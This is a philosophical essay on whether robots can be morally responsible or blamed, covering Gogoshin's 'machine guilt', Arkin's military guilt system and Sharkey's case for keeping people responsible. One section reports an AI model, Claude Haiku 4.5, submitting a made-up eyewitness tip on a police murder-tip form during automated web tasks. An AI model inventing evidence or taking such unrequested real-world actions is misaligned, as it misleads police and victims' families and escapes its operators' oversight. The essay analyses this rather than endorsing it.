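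People are also poor judges of one another's motives. They often praise a man for helping a stranger when he only wanted to impress onlookers, and they rarely ask why someone did the right thing. Gogoshin concludes that the practice of holding one another responsible identifies those who can reliably behave according to moral norms. A robot that could do so would be morally responsible, and so a member of the moral community. It would lack what Gogoshin calls moral autonomy, which requires acting directly for moral reasons, but Gogoshin suspects that many humans in the community lack it too.

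This describes much of what parents do with small children well. It fits adults less well because, as Strawson observed, people tend to stop resenting someone who turns out to have a good excuse. Gogoshin accepts that people ask about motives after a wrong, but treats this as relevant mainly to punishment, not to their first reaction. That seems to underestimate how often people revise their first reactions.

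The proposal also has an odd consequence for wrongdoers. Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that makes someone responsible. A robot that never stole would then be responsible, but a lifelong thief would not be, even if he fully understood what he was doing to his victims.

### Blame that its target cannot mind

According to Gogoshin, people learn from blame because it hurts, but a robot that felt nothing would not be hurt. Gogoshin argues that robots don't need to be hurt, because their makers can design them to follow the rules. This explains how a robot could behave well without blame, but not what people would be doing if they blamed it for behaving badly.

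Philosophers who see blame as communication think it calls for a response. According to Coleen Macnamara, that response is to feel guilt and express it by making amends. Dina Babushkina, who rejects blaming robots in *Robots to Blame?*, points out that they can neither feel guilt nor, in turn, be forgiven. Gogoshin calls the result a "blame vacuum", which could tempt people to look for a scapegoat.

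Gogoshin's first reply is that being responsible is different from being someone it makes sense to blame openly. A driver who died in a crash may be to blame for it, though nobody can reproach him now. But unlike the robot, he was once able to understand a reproach. The comparison would be closer if we were willing to hold responsible a driver who could never have understood one.

The second reply is that people already live among wrongdoers who can't give them what they want. A woman whose brother steals from her to pay for drugs may never get an apology she can believe. Gogoshin proposes "alternative accountability structures", institutions that would support victims and help such wrongdoers make amends, or make amends on their behalf. Similar institutions could deal with harm by robots. A fund that paid for the old man's operation and investigated his fall would help his daughter more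 than shouting at the robot would. The fund would help her whether or not the robot was a moral agent, so its usefulness is not evidence that the robot is one.

Gogoshin also suggests that engineers could build robots that learn from people's disapproval. The essay in The Gradient develops this idea under the name "machine guilt". It argues that social situations are too varied for fixed rules, so useful robots will have to learn from moral criticism. A robot with machine guilt would represent that it had done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and these representations would make it revise its assessment of its possible actions. It would not need to feel anything unpleasant.

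The essay's main example, taken from Robert Sparrow, is an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who are trying to surrender. The essay adds that the soldiers have laid down their arms and are waving white flags, and that the aircraft may have attacked because other enemy troops had recently used a false surrender as a trap. If the aircraft had machine guilt, criticism from its commanders would make it less likely to attack surrendering soldiers again. Ronald Arkin and colleagues have already built a rudimentary system in which guilt is a number that rises when a military robot does more damage than it estimated. Once the number is high enough, the robot loses the use of some of its weapons.

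Arkin's number is closer to a safety cut-out than to guilt, because it does not depend on whether the robot had an excuse. The essay's version is more promising, but its success depends on how the robot handles unfair criticism. A resident's son might complain that the robot should have forced his father to take a bath. If the robot treats every complaint as proof that it did wrong, it will learn to obey whoever complains most. To learn the right lesson, it would have to judge whether the complaint was justified, which requires much of the moral understanding that guilt was supposed to give it.

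If the robot could make that judgement, people who criticised it would be giving it reasons, not just operating a control. The daughter still could not be sure that it was sorry about her father.

### A false tip about a murder

In July 2026 an AI model made up a tip about an unsolved murder. A person who did the same might have been in serious trouble. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders late in the evening of 18 July. It falsely wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch.

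The model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide detectives. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several kinds of incident, including Claude submitting a sensitive form "when it should not have". The company judged that the incidents had minimal real-world impact.

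In the statement that ABC News quotes, the police criticized Anthropic, not the model. They said that technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information, that Anthropic must strengthen its safeguards, and that the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" was unacceptable. Rosenberg (2026) reports in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* that police officials also met Anthropic's representatives. The police thus blamed the company for an act that both her headline and ABC's attribute to the AI.

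If a temporary worker at Anthropic had sent the tip, the police would probably have wanted to question her, even if the company had supervised her badly. She could not have excused herself by saying that nobody had told her not to submit forms, because adults are expected to know not to invent evidence about a murder. The police may have ignored the model because they thought it wasn't something that can be blamed, or because only the company could do anything about the problem. We can't tell which from one public statement, nor can we tell how the victim's family would have felt.

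The case also shows how far such a model is from machine guilt. If told that the tip was wrong, Claude Haiku 4.5 might well agree and apologise. But it could make the same mistake the next day, because a conversation does not by itself retrain the model and only Anthropic could make a lasting correction.

### Keeping people responsible

The philosopher Deborah Johnson would say that the police criticised the right party. In 2006 she argued that computer systems are moral *entities* but not moral *agents*. They matter morally because they are part of what people do, and Sharkey takes the distinction to mean that designers and users can't pass their responsibility to the system. Johnson and Keith Miller later described such systems as "human-tethered". A man who holds a door open for someone carrying a parcel has done a good deed, but an automatic door that opens for her has not.

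The door is a little too easy as an example, since it would open just as readily for a burglar. A robot that noticed the parcel and chose to help would be a harder case. Sharkey replies that even robots that learn their behaviour depend on the people who designed their training. But a nurse's parents and teachers also shaped her, and they don't take the blame when she neglects a patient. A better reason to treat the robot differently is that its makers keep so much control over it. Parents can't retrain their grown-up daughter or withdraw her from use, whereas Anthropic can do both with its models. That is a strong reason to hold the company responsible for what its models do. It would be weaker for a robot that its makers had long since stopped controlling, so it doesn't rule out the possibility that some robot could be an agent.

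Sharkey concludes that people should keep robots out of roles that require moral decisions affecting human lives. Christof Heyns, then a United Nations human rights expert, had argued that robots understand too little about human situations to make lethal decisions, and that people have a right to have such decisions made by other people. Sharkey extends his argument from weapons to ordinary life, where a robot teacher would have to decide when to punish or restrain a child, and a robot carer would have to decide when to stop an old person from doing something risky. She is especially worried about robots that seem to understand more than they do, because people will be tempted to trust them with these decisions.

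Part of her case depends on robots judging badly, and that part has weakened since 2017. Language models now give moral advice that many people rate highly, although they still have trouble identifying the relevant facts on their own. Heyns's second point doesn't depend on how well robots judge. A resident could reasonably object to a machine deciding whether to lock his door at night, even if it decided as well as the average nurse.

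It won't always be easy to tell which tasks involve a moral decision. Suppose the old man falls, gets up unhurt and asks the robot not to tell his daughter. Reporting falls looks like a routine task, but the robot would now have to weigh his privacy against her wish to know and the risk that he will fall again. On Sharkey's view, the robot should call a nurse, and the nurse should decide what to tell the daughter.
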